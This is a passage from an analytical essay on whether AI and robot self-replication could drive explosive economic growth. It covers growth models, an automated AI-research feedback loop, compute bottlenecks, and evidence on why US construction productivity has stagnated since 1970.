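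All these rates also depend on people consuming nothing beyond what production requires. If they consumed half of output, Binder calculates, the economy would double about every 20 months. He considers this a cautious case. In the standard economic theory of saving, people decide how much to reinvest based on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. Most estimates of how quickly this happens imply that they would reinvest between half and all of output when returns are so high. Competition would also encourage saving. If two equal countries could both grow at a rate of 0.8, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

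Consumption and electrification together could nonetheless bring growth below the explosive threshold. Halving the 0.45 rate for solar power gives roughly 0.23, or about 25% a year. That would still be eight times the rate the IMF expects for 2026, but it leaves little room for other obstacles.

### Getting there from today's economy

The US economy makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and metal, to grow at its maximum rate right away. Binder therefore simulated the transition using a simpler version of the model, with 71 industries. In the simulation, robots and AI can do all the work from the start, and a planner decides where to invest while keeping consumption at its current level.

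Production of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires and can easily redirect resources to them. Construction takes somewhat longer. Electricity and other utilities take the longest, because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital for each unit of output.

| Energy output reaches | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock |
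|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's level | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

If plants run around the clock, construction delays lengthen the first doubling from 2.4 years to about four. The second doubling is faster in every case, because by then the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix of industries. This matches the turnpike theorems of growth theory. According to *Von Neumann's growth model*, they show that the best long-run plans stay close to the path of fastest expansion, much as a driver on a long trip takes the highway even if it isn't the most direct route.

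Tearing down existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most. Much of the surplus capital is housing, which is of little use for making robots, and people need most of the rest.

Growth can also start with a small investment. In a still simpler version, investors put 13% of GDP a year into a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes, and total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1% a year, it takes about twelve. The delay is this short because the robot economy keeps doubling, so a smaller start means it needs only a few more doublings to reach the same size. This makes it hard to stop growth just by keeping early investment low.

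### Three phases of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar doubling time by a different route, and they expect growth to begin before robots can do everything. In their first phase, AI directs human workers. People might wear cameras and microphones while AI systems give them step-by-step instructions, plan whole projects and spot waste. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, combining a doubling from better individual workers, a tripling from better-run companies and another doubling from office workers moving into manual jobs.

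Construction could benefit from this phase early, since it requires no new robots. But the tenfold estimate looks too high, because it assumes that AI could bring the average company up to the level of the very best. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses official data showing that plants at the 90th percentile produce about 50% more than average from the same inputs. He assumes that better management and technology could close only a third of that gap.

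In the second phase, robots take over physical work and begin to reproduce themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that this will start gradually, since people will have to help build the first advanced robots. In the third phase, tiny machines build things atom by atom, which *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a 2026 podcast summary from Forethought, calls "atomically precise manufacturing".

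Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could reproduce by comparing what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Running factories at night and managing them better could cut that to a year or less. As a check, Davidson and Hadshar consider a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but the need for new factories raises their estimate to one or two years, and savings on human staff then lower it to about one.

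This method is easier to follow than Binder's but leaves out more. A manufacturer's accounts include its own buildings and machines but not the power plants and mines that supply it. Power plants are among the slowest things to multiply in Binder's model.

The biggest difference comes after the first few doublings. Binder holds technology fixed, so the growth rate settles down. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them, as has happened with many other products, and a robot that costs half as much to make can multiply twice as fast. They think the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If it took three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take a year and a half in total, and the three after that nine months. They suggest that robots might eventually double in days or weeks,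 citing fruit flies, which can double in days, and rats, which take about six weeks.

For an automated economy to double every year or two, buildings would have to become cheaper along with everything else. But the relative price of US structures has risen for decades, even as builders gained experience, so the pattern Davidson and Hadshar rely on has not held in construction. Robots might change that, but there is no historical downward trend in building costs to extrapolate.

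### If people still have to do one task in 20

All these estimates depend on full automation. Binder acknowledges this, and argues that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen. His definition requires only mining, manufacturing, construction and utilities to run without people, since whether AI can replace babysitters or lawyers doesn't affect how fast factories multiply.

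Holden Karnofsky, who started the project behind Binder's series, had already conceded in *Weak point in "most important century": full automation* that any tasks left for people would have to be "quite a small and limited set". Binder replies that leftover tasks would slow growth later than critics suppose, because workers who lose their other jobs can do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, everybody could switch to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

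This seems to contradict Jones and Tonetti's model, in which infinite productivity at 95% of tasks raises output only 3.6 times. The two results differ mainly in what happens to the workers. In the 3.6 figure, people doing the last 5% of tasks get no help from those whose jobs have disappeared. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for AI research that allows workers to move. With a share α of tasks automated and an elasticity of substitution σ between tasks, the most that output can rise is:

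(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

With α = 0.95 and σ = 0, meaning that no task can replace another, the answer is exactly 20. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, it is 72, which is 20 times their 3.6. Binder's figure therefore rests on a cautious assumption about substitution between tasks but a very optimistic one about people.

Suppose the remaining 5% of work is wiring and inspecting buildings. Output could grow twentyfold only if every worker became an electrician or an inspector. If only a quarter of them could, output would rise fivefold before the shortage returned. The limit would also be fivefold if every worker could retrain but the remaining tasks made up a fifth of all work. CURT's reports of too few electricians for the current AI buildout suggest that retraining is slow, although wages would be much higher in a much larger boom.

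Even in Binder's version, an economy that doubled every year would reach the limit in less than five years, because twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings. He expects machines to have taken over the last tasks by then. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes two conditions under which they wouldn't. If an essential physical task can't be automated at any cost, people keep doing it however much computing power there is. If the task is only very expensive to automate, people may still do it as long as computing power is limited. Wiring a building may not meet either condition, but the argument for a twentyfold expansion doesn't rule them out.

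The economy could grow explosively for several years even if some work still required humans, provided that this work was a small share of the total and many people could learn to do it. This is a stronger answer to the weak-links argument than assuming full automation, but it doesn't show that such growth could continue after those years.

### Old data, perfect planning and physical output

Because the tables describe 2017, they show how companies produced things when workers were expensive and capital was cheap. Binder expects robots to use better methods. They wouldn't need offices, payroll departments or vehicles with cabs, and companies in a fast-growing economy would prefer cheap buildings that wear out quickly to expensive ones that last for decades. Reviving older, more labor-intensive methods would also help. He estimates that these changes together could raise the maximum rate to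 between 1 and 2 a year, for doubling times of four to eight months. Several of the adjustments are rough guesses, particularly the one for less durable capital.

Binder also finds that the maximum rate for the US economy has more than halved since 1947, as companies replaced workers with machines and so needed more capital for each unit of output. If that decline has continued at the same pace, data for 2026 would give a rate perhaps a tenth lower than the 2017 tables. The age of the data therefore matters little compared with the uncertainty about energy or leftover human work.

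The planner is a more serious simplification, because it knows every industry's needs in advance, never builds the wrong factory and never has to persuade anyone to lend money. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) distinguishes an economy's technical ability to copy itself from its ability to generate enough savings to pay for the copying. An economy could have the first without the second. Markets would also face shortages that a planner avoids. Binder himself expects investors to bid up machinery prices and construction wages at first, which would make physical goods more expensive before they became cheaper.

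Input-output tables also record only what industries produce and buy from one another, so land and building permits don't appear as scarce inputs. Binder excludes time spent in suppliers' order queues and assumes that AI eliminates regulatory delays. He expects construction to move to more permissive places if one government blocks it. The maximum rate is thus a physical limit under existing production methods, not a forecast of how fast companies would build.

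Binder measures growth in physical output, which could differ widely from growth in GDP. If manufactured goods and buildings account for 30% of spending and double in a year, while everything else grows 2%, GDP grows about 31%. If falling prices cut their share to 10%, GDP grows only about 12% with the same doubling. The gap would be smaller in an economy that reinvested half its output, because new machines and buildings count toward GDP and would still make up half of all spending. Explosive GDP growth therefore depends on people continuing to spend a large part of their income on building more factories, even after factories become cheap.

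## The view that fast growth needs little new building

GDP measures the value of what an economy produces, so it can grow because people make more things or better ones. Binder's calculation covers only the first kind of growth, in which the number of machines and buildings increases. On a third view, AI would mainly bring the second kind, through better designs, better software and cheaper expertise that existing factories and offices could use. Slow construction would then matter less than it does on either of the other views.

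### Valuable goods that weigh little

As people get richer, they spend more on things whose price depends little on their size. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an essay by an engineer who works on AI systems, calls this "dematerialized" consumption. Few people would have a use for ten houses and ten airplanes, so a very rich society might instead buy semiconductors, medical devices and more elaborate hospitals.

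The engineer's main example is an MRI scanner, which often costs more than $1 million. Much of the price comes from its superconducting magnet. Making the magnet takes specialized equipment, which is expensive because its makers have to cover the pay of skilled staff by selling only a few units. Skilled work throughout the supply chain accounts for a large part of the scanner's cost. If it accounted for 80% and AI did it for free, the same budget would buy five times as many scanners. The 80% is only an illustration, as the engineer got a cost breakdown from an AI model and didn't trust its exact figures.

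The essay concedes that with today's technology, nobody could afford to expand the world's physical capital tenfold in ten years, or 26% a year. South Korea's capital stock grew about 13% a year at its fastest, and China's electricity production grew about 14% a year from 2004 to 2007. But skilled people were scarce in both countries, and the engineer sees no theoretical limit on how productive new kinds of equipment could be.

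This argument works better for equipment than for structures. Elaborate hospitals and semiconductor fabs have to be built, and much of that labor is manual work on site, which cheap expertise alone would not replace. The argument is also about consumption, but in Binder's fastest-growing economy almost all output goes into new capital, and construction makes up nearly a fifth of output. Lighter consumer goods would help an economy that grows by improving its products much more than one that grows by building more of the same factories.

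### A research loop on existing chips

AI research could speed up without any new buildings. A company that develops a better AI model can put it to work on research almost immediately. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of this feedback loop, in which better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the chips it already has, and those researchers find still better algorithms. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the first systems able to do all AI development might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months.

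Existing chips could run AI equivalent to a very large research staff. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, once AI matches human experts at running costs similar to today's. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and AI models have used about half a million tokens per task on research tasks that take a person up to a working day.

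Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from growth economics:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, and λ measures how much progress extra effort brings. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

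Estimates for three areas of AI research average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. At these values, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. But in two of the three areas, the plausible range for λ/β includes values below one, at which progress would slow down. This form of the equation also ignores any need for more computing power.

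*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects this loop to the rest of the economy. In the model, a technological loop links several research sectors, so that better software helps to design better chips, which help to improve software. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

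*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check this condition with a table. The numbers below are invented.

| Effect on | 1% better software | 1% more computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in software | +0.8% | +0.5% |
| Yearly addition to computing power | +0.4% | +0.5% |

Software and computing power can keep accelerating together because each also helps the other, and the table's largest eigenvalue is 1.12, above the threshold of 1. Neither could do so alone. A 1% improvement in software speeds up further improvement by only 0.8%, so progress would slow if nobody could build more data centers or fabs and computing power stayed fixed. With the averages that Chan and colleagues use, the 0.8 would instead be 1 − β + λ, or 1.39, and software could accelerate alone.

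In the full model described in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, growth becomes explosive once only 13% of tasks are automated in every sector, including research. Automating 8% would be enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in ordinary production, because returns to research have diminished much less for chips. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, and modeled output becomes infinite within six years.

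These thresholds are low partly because the model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one, which prevents bottlenecks in some tasks from limiting output. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but find that AI could overcome them if it took over new tasks fast enough. They also warn that in an economy just past the threshold, growth might take many decades to explode.

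The economic loop depends on construction, because turning higher output into more computing power takes fabs, data centers and power plants. The column lists "physical constraints on building compute" among what will decide whether and how fast growth accelerates. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%. It gives 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips, which is the loop that needs the most building.

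### Does better software need more computing power?

A company with 20 million AI researchers might not have enough chips to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, these companies used far more of it per employee.

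That pattern has two possible explanations. If only the total amount of computing power matters, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is about 2.6, and research could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the models they want to improve, and the cost of such experiments has risen faster than researchers' pay. If they do need experiments that large, the elasticity is close to zero, and extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

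Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would matter little, but a ratio that changed over time could make both elasticities wrong.

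Even with an elasticity of one, research on a fixed stock of chips might not accelerate. It does so only if (1 − γ)λ is greater than β, where γ is computing power's share of research effort. If the averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β reflect a period when researchers and computing power grew together, γ would have to be below 28%. The true share is probably higher, since one estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training leading models.

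Past improvements in software may have depended on bigger computers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which today's language models are based. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes bring larger gains when computing budgets are larger.

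Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this with the equation C = min(A, T) · T, where C is what AI can do, A is the quality of its software, and T is the computing power used for training. If T stops growing, better software helps only until A equals T. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further by treating computing power for experiments as the only input to software progress. That assumption rules out a software-only explosion, so the paper's forecasts can't show whether one is possible.

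Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI is to speeding up its own progress without more chips or people. For that to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale, would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain from using AI, and the company's models gained 16 points over roughly the same period, or 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The fourfold figure is probably too high, but the gain per point seems to be growing. In a July note for METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, two of these researchers wrote that they didn't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

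More computing power doesn't always require more buildings. Companies can shift chips from other uses to research, or replace old chips with better ones. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If a company spent the same amount on chips every year, its computing power would eventually grow by about 41% a year, perhaps without extra floor space if the new chips used no more electricity per dollar. That is much slower than the recent growth in AI computing power, which has more than doubled each year, and fabs would still have to make the replacement chips.

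### From better AI to higher output

Jones estimates that, because of weak links, suddenly having infinite software would make the United States only about 2% richer, a gain equal to software's share of GDP. This one-time gain is roughly one ordinary year of growth.

Jones's rule of thumb is that an infinite supply of something would raise GDP by that thing's share of GDP. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, while his model with Tonetti uses 0.3.

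| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in output from infinite software |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.75 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 20% |

Explosive growth would need far more than this. Even at an elasticity of one, people would keep spending the same 2% of their income on software however cheap it became. If everything else grew 2% a year, software output would then have to multiply about 190,000-fold every year to raise total growth to 30%.

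But this example counts software only as a product. AI that designed better drugs, motors or crops would raise productivity in the other 98% of the economy. Jones himself says growth could accelerate if billions of virtual research assistants invented better chips, robots and medical technologies. His calculation is a good reason to doubt that better apps would transform GDP, but it doesn't show how much AI could achieve by speeding up research in every industry.

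Research outside AI often needs physical facilities. Davidson and Hadshar expect that some technologies won't advance faster until the economy has built more infrastructure for experiments. Chan and colleagues add that even AI far better than people at most work might not speed up technology much, because experiments, specialized supply chains and regulation take time. In AI research, a program can test a change and measure the result by itself, while tests in biology are slower, costlier and harder to interpret.

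AI could therefore become much better at improving AI without becoming much more useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues call skill at improving AI a narrow capability and usefulness across the economy a broad one, and only the narrow kind is needed to keep the software loop running. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

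AI may be able to improve faster without new construction, at least for a time, if researchers can get by with the chips they have. Explosive growth in world output would take much more. Suppose output and equipment both grow 30% a year with a fixed workforce. In Choi and Lee's equation, productivity then has to rise about 18% a year if structures grow just as fast, and about 25% if builders only replace structures that wear out. The higher figure is 28 times the average growth rate for US private business productivity since 1987. Better ideas could make up for the missing buildings only if AI raised productivity that quickly across the whole economy and firms could replace structures with other inputs as easily as in the equation.

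## Why construction productivity has stagnated

The average US construction worker produced about 40% less in 2020 than in 1970, after adjusting for prices. Goolsbee and Syverson (2022) calculated this from the national accounts in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think construction is inherently hard to make more productive, because sites differ and the parts are heavy and cheap. Others blame land-use rules and an industry made up of tiny firms.

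AI might remove either the physical or the regulatory obstacle to higher construction productivity and leave the other in place. A project built by robots that can cope with uneven ground and unfamiliar plans would still have to wait for zoning approval, and zoning reform wouldn't make heavy materials like concrete easier to handle.

### Fifty years of decline

Goolsbee and Syverson measure labor productivity as value added (an industry's revenue minus what it pays other firms for materials and services) per full-time worker. By this measure, construction improved faster than the whole economy through the 1950s and well into the 1960s. Around 1970 its productivity began to fall by about 1% a year, and by 2020 both labor productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) were below their 1950 levels. Over the same 70 years, output per worker rose more than ninefold in manufacturing, which also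 involves assembling physical objects.

Other estimates of the decline are a little smaller. Goldman Sachs' *Why Has Productivity in the US Construction Industry Stagnated?* puts it at 0.6% a year since 1965, while productivity in the wider economy grew 1.6% a year. A related Goldman Sachs report puts the decline at 30% between 1970 and 2024.

A shortage of machines doesn't explain the decline. Construction's capital stock grew 7.8-fold between 1950 and 2020, compared with 6.5-fold for the economy, and its capital per worker also grew slightly faster than elsewhere. The prices of builders' materials rose about as fast as prices in general, their workers' pay rose only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than other workers', and their profit margins barely changed. Yet from 1970 on, the price of their output rose 5.47% a year, against 3.37% for the economy as a whole. This means either that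 builders were using more labor and materials for each building, or that the price index was wrong.

Goolsbee and Syverson found that builders had become less efficient with materials as well as labor. Output per unit of purchased materials and services has fallen since the late 1960s, while it has slowly risen in the rest of the economy. Construction statistics may miss some productivity gains, because when builders buy finished windows and roof trusses instead of making them on site, the gain shows up in manufacturing. In *Productivity Growth in Construction Value Chains*, Kuusi, Kulvik and Junnonen use data on 12 European countries to argue that studying building firms without their suppliers gives too narrow a picture. But in the United States, purchases from other firms fell from 60.5% of construction revenue in the early 1950s to 48.9% in recent years. A large shift of work into factories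 should have raised that share, unless builders were also cutting back on subcontractors, whose services count as purchases.

In many industries, efficient producers take business from inefficient ones, which raises average productivity even when no single firm improves. Goolsbee and Syverson looked for this shift among US states between 1972 and 2017. States with more productive builders did not gain a larger share of the country's construction, and over five-year periods they tended to lose share. The University of Chicago's business school lists Alaska, Michigan and California among the productive states that should have gained. A builder in Michigan can't ship houses to Virginia, so competition between states is weak, and strict land-use rules could weaken it further in places like California.

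### How a price index can hide progress

Statisticians can't count houses and bridges in the same unit, so they measure construction output by adding up what people spend on it and dividing by a price index, called a *deflator*. If the deflator rises faster than construction prices actually do, the figures understate growth in output.

If a price deflator misses improvements in quality, it understates productivity growth. Suppose ten workers build ten houses in 1990 and sell them for $200,000 each, or $2 million in total. In 2020, ten workers again build ten houses, which sell for $500,000 each, or $5 million in total. If the deflator has risen by a factor of 2.5, output in 1990 prices is still $2 million, and measured productivity hasn't grown. But suppose the new houses have better insulation and finishes, and a house built to the 1990 standard would sell for only $400,000 in 2020. Prices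 for the same quality have then doubled, so output is $2.5 million in 1990 prices, and productivity has grown 25%, or about 0.75% a year.

Some deflators track the prices of labor and materials instead of finished buildings, so they can hide productivity gains. Suppose wages and material prices double, but builders learn to use 20% less of everything, so a house costs only 60% more. The deflator still doubles, so each new house counts as only 0.8 of an old one, even though the two are identical. Measured output per house falls by 20%, just as inputs do, so measured productivity doesn't change.

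Measured productivity growth in construction depends heavily on the choice of deflator. When Goolsbee and Syverson replaced the construction deflator with the GDP deflator, construction productivity grew almost as fast as productivity in the whole economy. They don't conclude that the construction deflator is wrong, since building prices may really have risen faster than other prices.

Federal Reserve economists Garcia and Molloy (2025) estimated how wrong the official figures for construction productivity growth could be in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*. They focused on the Census Bureau's price index for new single-family houses, which affects nearly half of measured construction output. The bureau adjusts this index for floor area, bathrooms, garages and several other features, but not for insulation, countertops or workmanship.

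| Test for hidden improvements in new houses | Possible error, points a year |
|---|---|
| Cost of eight fixed designs in a builders' price guide, 1987 and 2019 | about 0 |
| Savings from lower energy use | 0.2 |
| Assume every new house went from ordinary to high quality | about 0.5 |
| Assume unmeasured features matter as much as measured ones | up to 0.8 |

The last two rows are deliberately generous, because unmeasured features probably didn't improve as much as measured ones. Measured features improved a great deal; for example, the share of new houses with at least three bathrooms rose from 11% in the 1980s to 35% in the 2010s.

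Garcia and Molloy estimate that the error for all construction is less than 0.75 points a year, even when they use the highest figure and add the other errors they could identify. Correcting for it would turn the official decline in productivity between 1987 and 2019 into roughly no change. But an error of that size would explain only about a third of the 2.1-point gap in annual growth between construction prices and other prices since 1970. A correction of similar size by Goldman Sachs raises average construction productivity growth for 1990 to 2024 from −1.0% to −0.3% a year.

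The error may be larger for some kinds of structure. Better roads last longer between repairs, and a price index that accounts for this rises 2% a year more slowly than one that doesn't, according to a paper summarized in Brookings' *Quality adjusted price indices to improve productivity measures in highway construction*.

### Counting homes, hours and tasks

Researchers can avoid deflators by counting homes. Goolsbee and Syverson divided the homes completed each year by the number of people employed in building them. D'Amico and colleagues made a longer series using the employees of general contractors, the firms that manage whole building projects. Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, compared the labor hours that go into a given area of housing.

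| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Single-family homes per employee (Goolsbee and Syverson) | 2.63 in the early 1990s | 2.35 in the late 2010s |
| Apartments and other multi-family homes per employee (Goolsbee and Syverson) | 10.6 in the early 1990s | 10.0 in the late 2010s |
| Homes per general-contractor employee (D'Amico and colleagues) | 0.96 in 1939 | 0.98 in 2022 |
| Labor hours per 100 square feet of housing (Potter) | 85 in 1962 | 86.5 recently |

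Over the period in the third row, the US auto industry went from building about 5 cars per worker to about 25.

Houses have grown larger, so counting homes built per worker understates productivity growth. Measured by floor area, output per worker in single-family building rose about 0.5% a year after 1990, a quarter of the rate for the whole economy. Apartment building showed no clear trend. Renovation also skews the count, because workers who remodel kitchens are counted as construction employees but add no new homes. D'Amico and colleagues estimate that renovation's share of residential construction spending rose from 25% in 1970 to 37% in 2024, while Potter puts the share at nearly half. D'Amico and colleagues conclude that productivity would be flat at best after adjusting for both house size and renovation.

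The evidence on individual tasks, such as framing a wall or laying pipe, is more mixed. Goodrum, Haas and Glover, cited by Garcia and Molloy, compared 200 tasks and found that productivity rose 31% on average between 1976 and 1998, or about 1.2% a year. Potter looked at 40 tasks in price guides from 1954, 1985 and 2003 and found no average improvement in labor productivity.

Even if crews got faster at each task, a building could take as much work as before because it involves more tasks. Potter points out that a modern house has to withstand stronger winds and earthquakes than one from the 1960s, so framers install more metal ties and anchors. Some of the apparent stagnation may therefore reflect extra work that made buildings safer. The average single-family house also took longer to build in 2019 than in the mid-1980s, 7.0 months compared with 6.2, according to Garcia and Molloy.

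### The case that buildings are hard to improve by nature

Potter, who studies infrastructure at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, attributes most of the problem to the nature of construction. Factories become efficient by repeating the same operations many times, but building sites differ in slope, soil and utility connections. The United States also has about 20,000 local permitting authorities, each with its own requirements. Volumes are small too. Americans buy about 15 million cars and 100 million smartphones a year but only about a million new single-family houses, and most other kinds of building are far rarer.

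Building houses in factories has not ended the stagnation. Each factory-made section needs extra structure to survive the journey and extra connectors to join it to other sections. Because the sections are so bulky, a factory can usually serve only customers within about a day's drive. US mobile homes therefore come from dozens of factories, each too small to gain much from mass production.

Materials make up roughly half the cost of building a house, and lumber, drywall and concrete are already among the cheapest things people make, by weight or volume. If robots did all the work on site for free, construction costs would fall by about half. To reduce costs further, mines, mills and cement plants would have to produce materials more cheaply.

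Some of Goldman Sachs' figures support Potter's view. Bulldozers, concrete mixers and cranes have been available since the 1950s, and the bank's economists describe later advances as incremental. Machinery's share of construction costs rose from 4% in 1948 to 12% in 1968, then fell to 10% in the 1970s and has stayed there. Prefabricated homes made up about a third of new housing at their peak in the 1960s and now make up about 5%.

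But Goldman Sachs also estimates that new technology has added 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth in construction since 1965, compared with 1 to 1.3 points in other industries. That difference of at most half a point explains less than a quarter of the 2.2-point gap in annual productivity growth between construction and the wider economy. The reason for the retreat from prefabrication is also unclear. Potter blames its costs, while Garcia and Molloy mention building codes as a possible reason why factory-made homes remain uncommon.

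### The case that rules keep builders small

The strongest evidence against a natural limit on construction productivity is that it grew quickly in the mid-20th century, when sites were as varied and materials as heavy as they are now. D'Amico and colleagues find that the number of homes built per construction worker was flat from 1900 to the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970 and then fell sharply. During the rise, it often grew faster than the number of cars built per autoworker.

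In the 1960s, builders also worked on a scale that is now rare. The largest bought tracts of more than 5,000 acres and put up thousands of homes on each. Among 3,600 parcels that developers bought for single-family housing between 2013 and 2018, the median size was seven acres, and almost none exceeded 1,000. The share of homes in large projects has fallen by more than a third since the 1960s.

D'Amico and colleagues think land-use rules caused much of this change. In their model, the chance that a local board approves a project of b homes is:

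chance of approval = (b₀/b)^ρ

Here b₀ is a project size small enough to be sure of approval, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strict the rules are. If ρ is 0.5, a developer who proposes four times as many homes halves the chance of approval, so the expected number of homes only doubles. Developers respond by proposing smaller projects. A manager can supervise two sites with a hundred houses each far more easily than a hundred sites with two, so smaller projects lead to smaller firms. Small firms have less reason to pay for new methods because they can spread the cost over only a few houses.

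The industry looks much as this model predicts. About 40% of workers in new single-family housing are at firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2% in manufacturing. Builders with at least 500 employees complete four times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than 20. Since 1970, patents per employee have risen sharply in manufacturing and declined in construction.

D'Amico and colleagues estimate that US homebuilders would be about 60% more productive if they had the same mix of firm sizes as manufacturers, and an April 2026 version of their paper repeats the figure. They assumed, without measuring it, that roughly half of the link between size and productivity is causal and that the rest arises because good builders grow large. Counts of employees also leave out subcontractors, so a large builder that hires out more of the work can look more productive than it is.

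Even a full 60% gain would not let construction catch up with other industries. According to Goldman Sachs' figures, economy-wide productivity has roughly tripled relative to construction productivity since 1970. The 60% gain would reduce that ratio to about 1.8.

Regulation also appears to be a partial cause. Garcia and Molloy estimated productivity growth in single-family building for about 300 metropolitan areas between 1980 and 2019 and found that it was lower where land-use rules were stricter. Slow permit approval had the strongest link to lower growth. But rules, location and the other local characteristics they examined together explained only about a quarter of the differences in growth between areas. Goldman Sachs estimates that tighter regulation has reduced construction productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points a year since the 1960s. Without that effect, productivity would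 have grown 0.1% a year instead of falling 0.6%, but its growth would still have been 1.5 points below that of the wider economy.

The timing only partly supports the argument that rules caused the stagnation. Land-use lawsuits multiplied after the early 1970s, just as homebuilding fell behind car-making in productivity. But homes per worker were also flat between 1900 and the mid-1930s, long before the rules that D'Amico and colleagues blame. Potter's figures also cast doubt on the productivity boom itself, since the labor needed for 100 square feet of housing fell only from 85 hours in 1962 to 82 in 1969, or about 0.5% a year. Lax rules may have allowed productivity to grow, but something else must explain why it began growing quickly only after 1935.

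### Stagnation in other countries

In *Stagnant Construction Productivity Is a Worldwide Problem*, Potter finds stagnation in many places with quite different laws, which suggests that American rules are not the main cause. In Japan, for instance, construction productivity has been flat since the 1970s. Potter uses databases that record output and inputs by industry for dozens of countries, some of them back to 1970.

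Goolsbee and Syverson reach a similar result for 29 mostly rich countries between 1996 and 2019. Construction productivity fell in 16 of them and grew by an average of 0.4% a year across all 29, compared with 1.6% for their whole economies. Garcia and Molloy cite a study by the consulting firm McKinsey in which construction productivity growth was below 1% a year in 22 of 38 countries, including France, Spain, Malaysia and Colombia, between 1995 and 2015.

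This is good evidence that rules specific to the United States are not the main cause. It is weaker evidence that the nature of building limits productivity, because many countries could have tightened their own rules over the same decades. Construction productivity also rose in 13 of the 29 countries, which would be hard to explain if building could not become more productive. Goldman Sachs finds that the United States tightened land-use rules the most among the large rich economies it compared, and describes the American decline as the most acute. Most likely, construction productivity improves slowly almost everywhere, and American rules have made the problem worse in the United States.

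### From houses to data centers and fabs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from housing, where the data are best. A takeoff would depend more on data centers, chip factories and power plants, which are large projects that a few wealthy companies commission repeatedly.

The official figures that come closest to covering fabs are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction Labor Productivity* (2025), which covers four kinds of building and uses a deflator suited to each. Together, the four kinds account for about an eighth of construction employment.

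| Type of construction | Recent change in labor productivity |
|---|---|
| Industrial buildings | up 45.7% in 2023 and 16.0% in 2024 |
| Single-family homes | down in 2022 and 2023, up 6.1% in 2024 |
| Multi-family homes | up from 2019 to 2023, down 12.8% in 2024 |
| Highways, streets and bridges | down every year from 2021 to 2024 |

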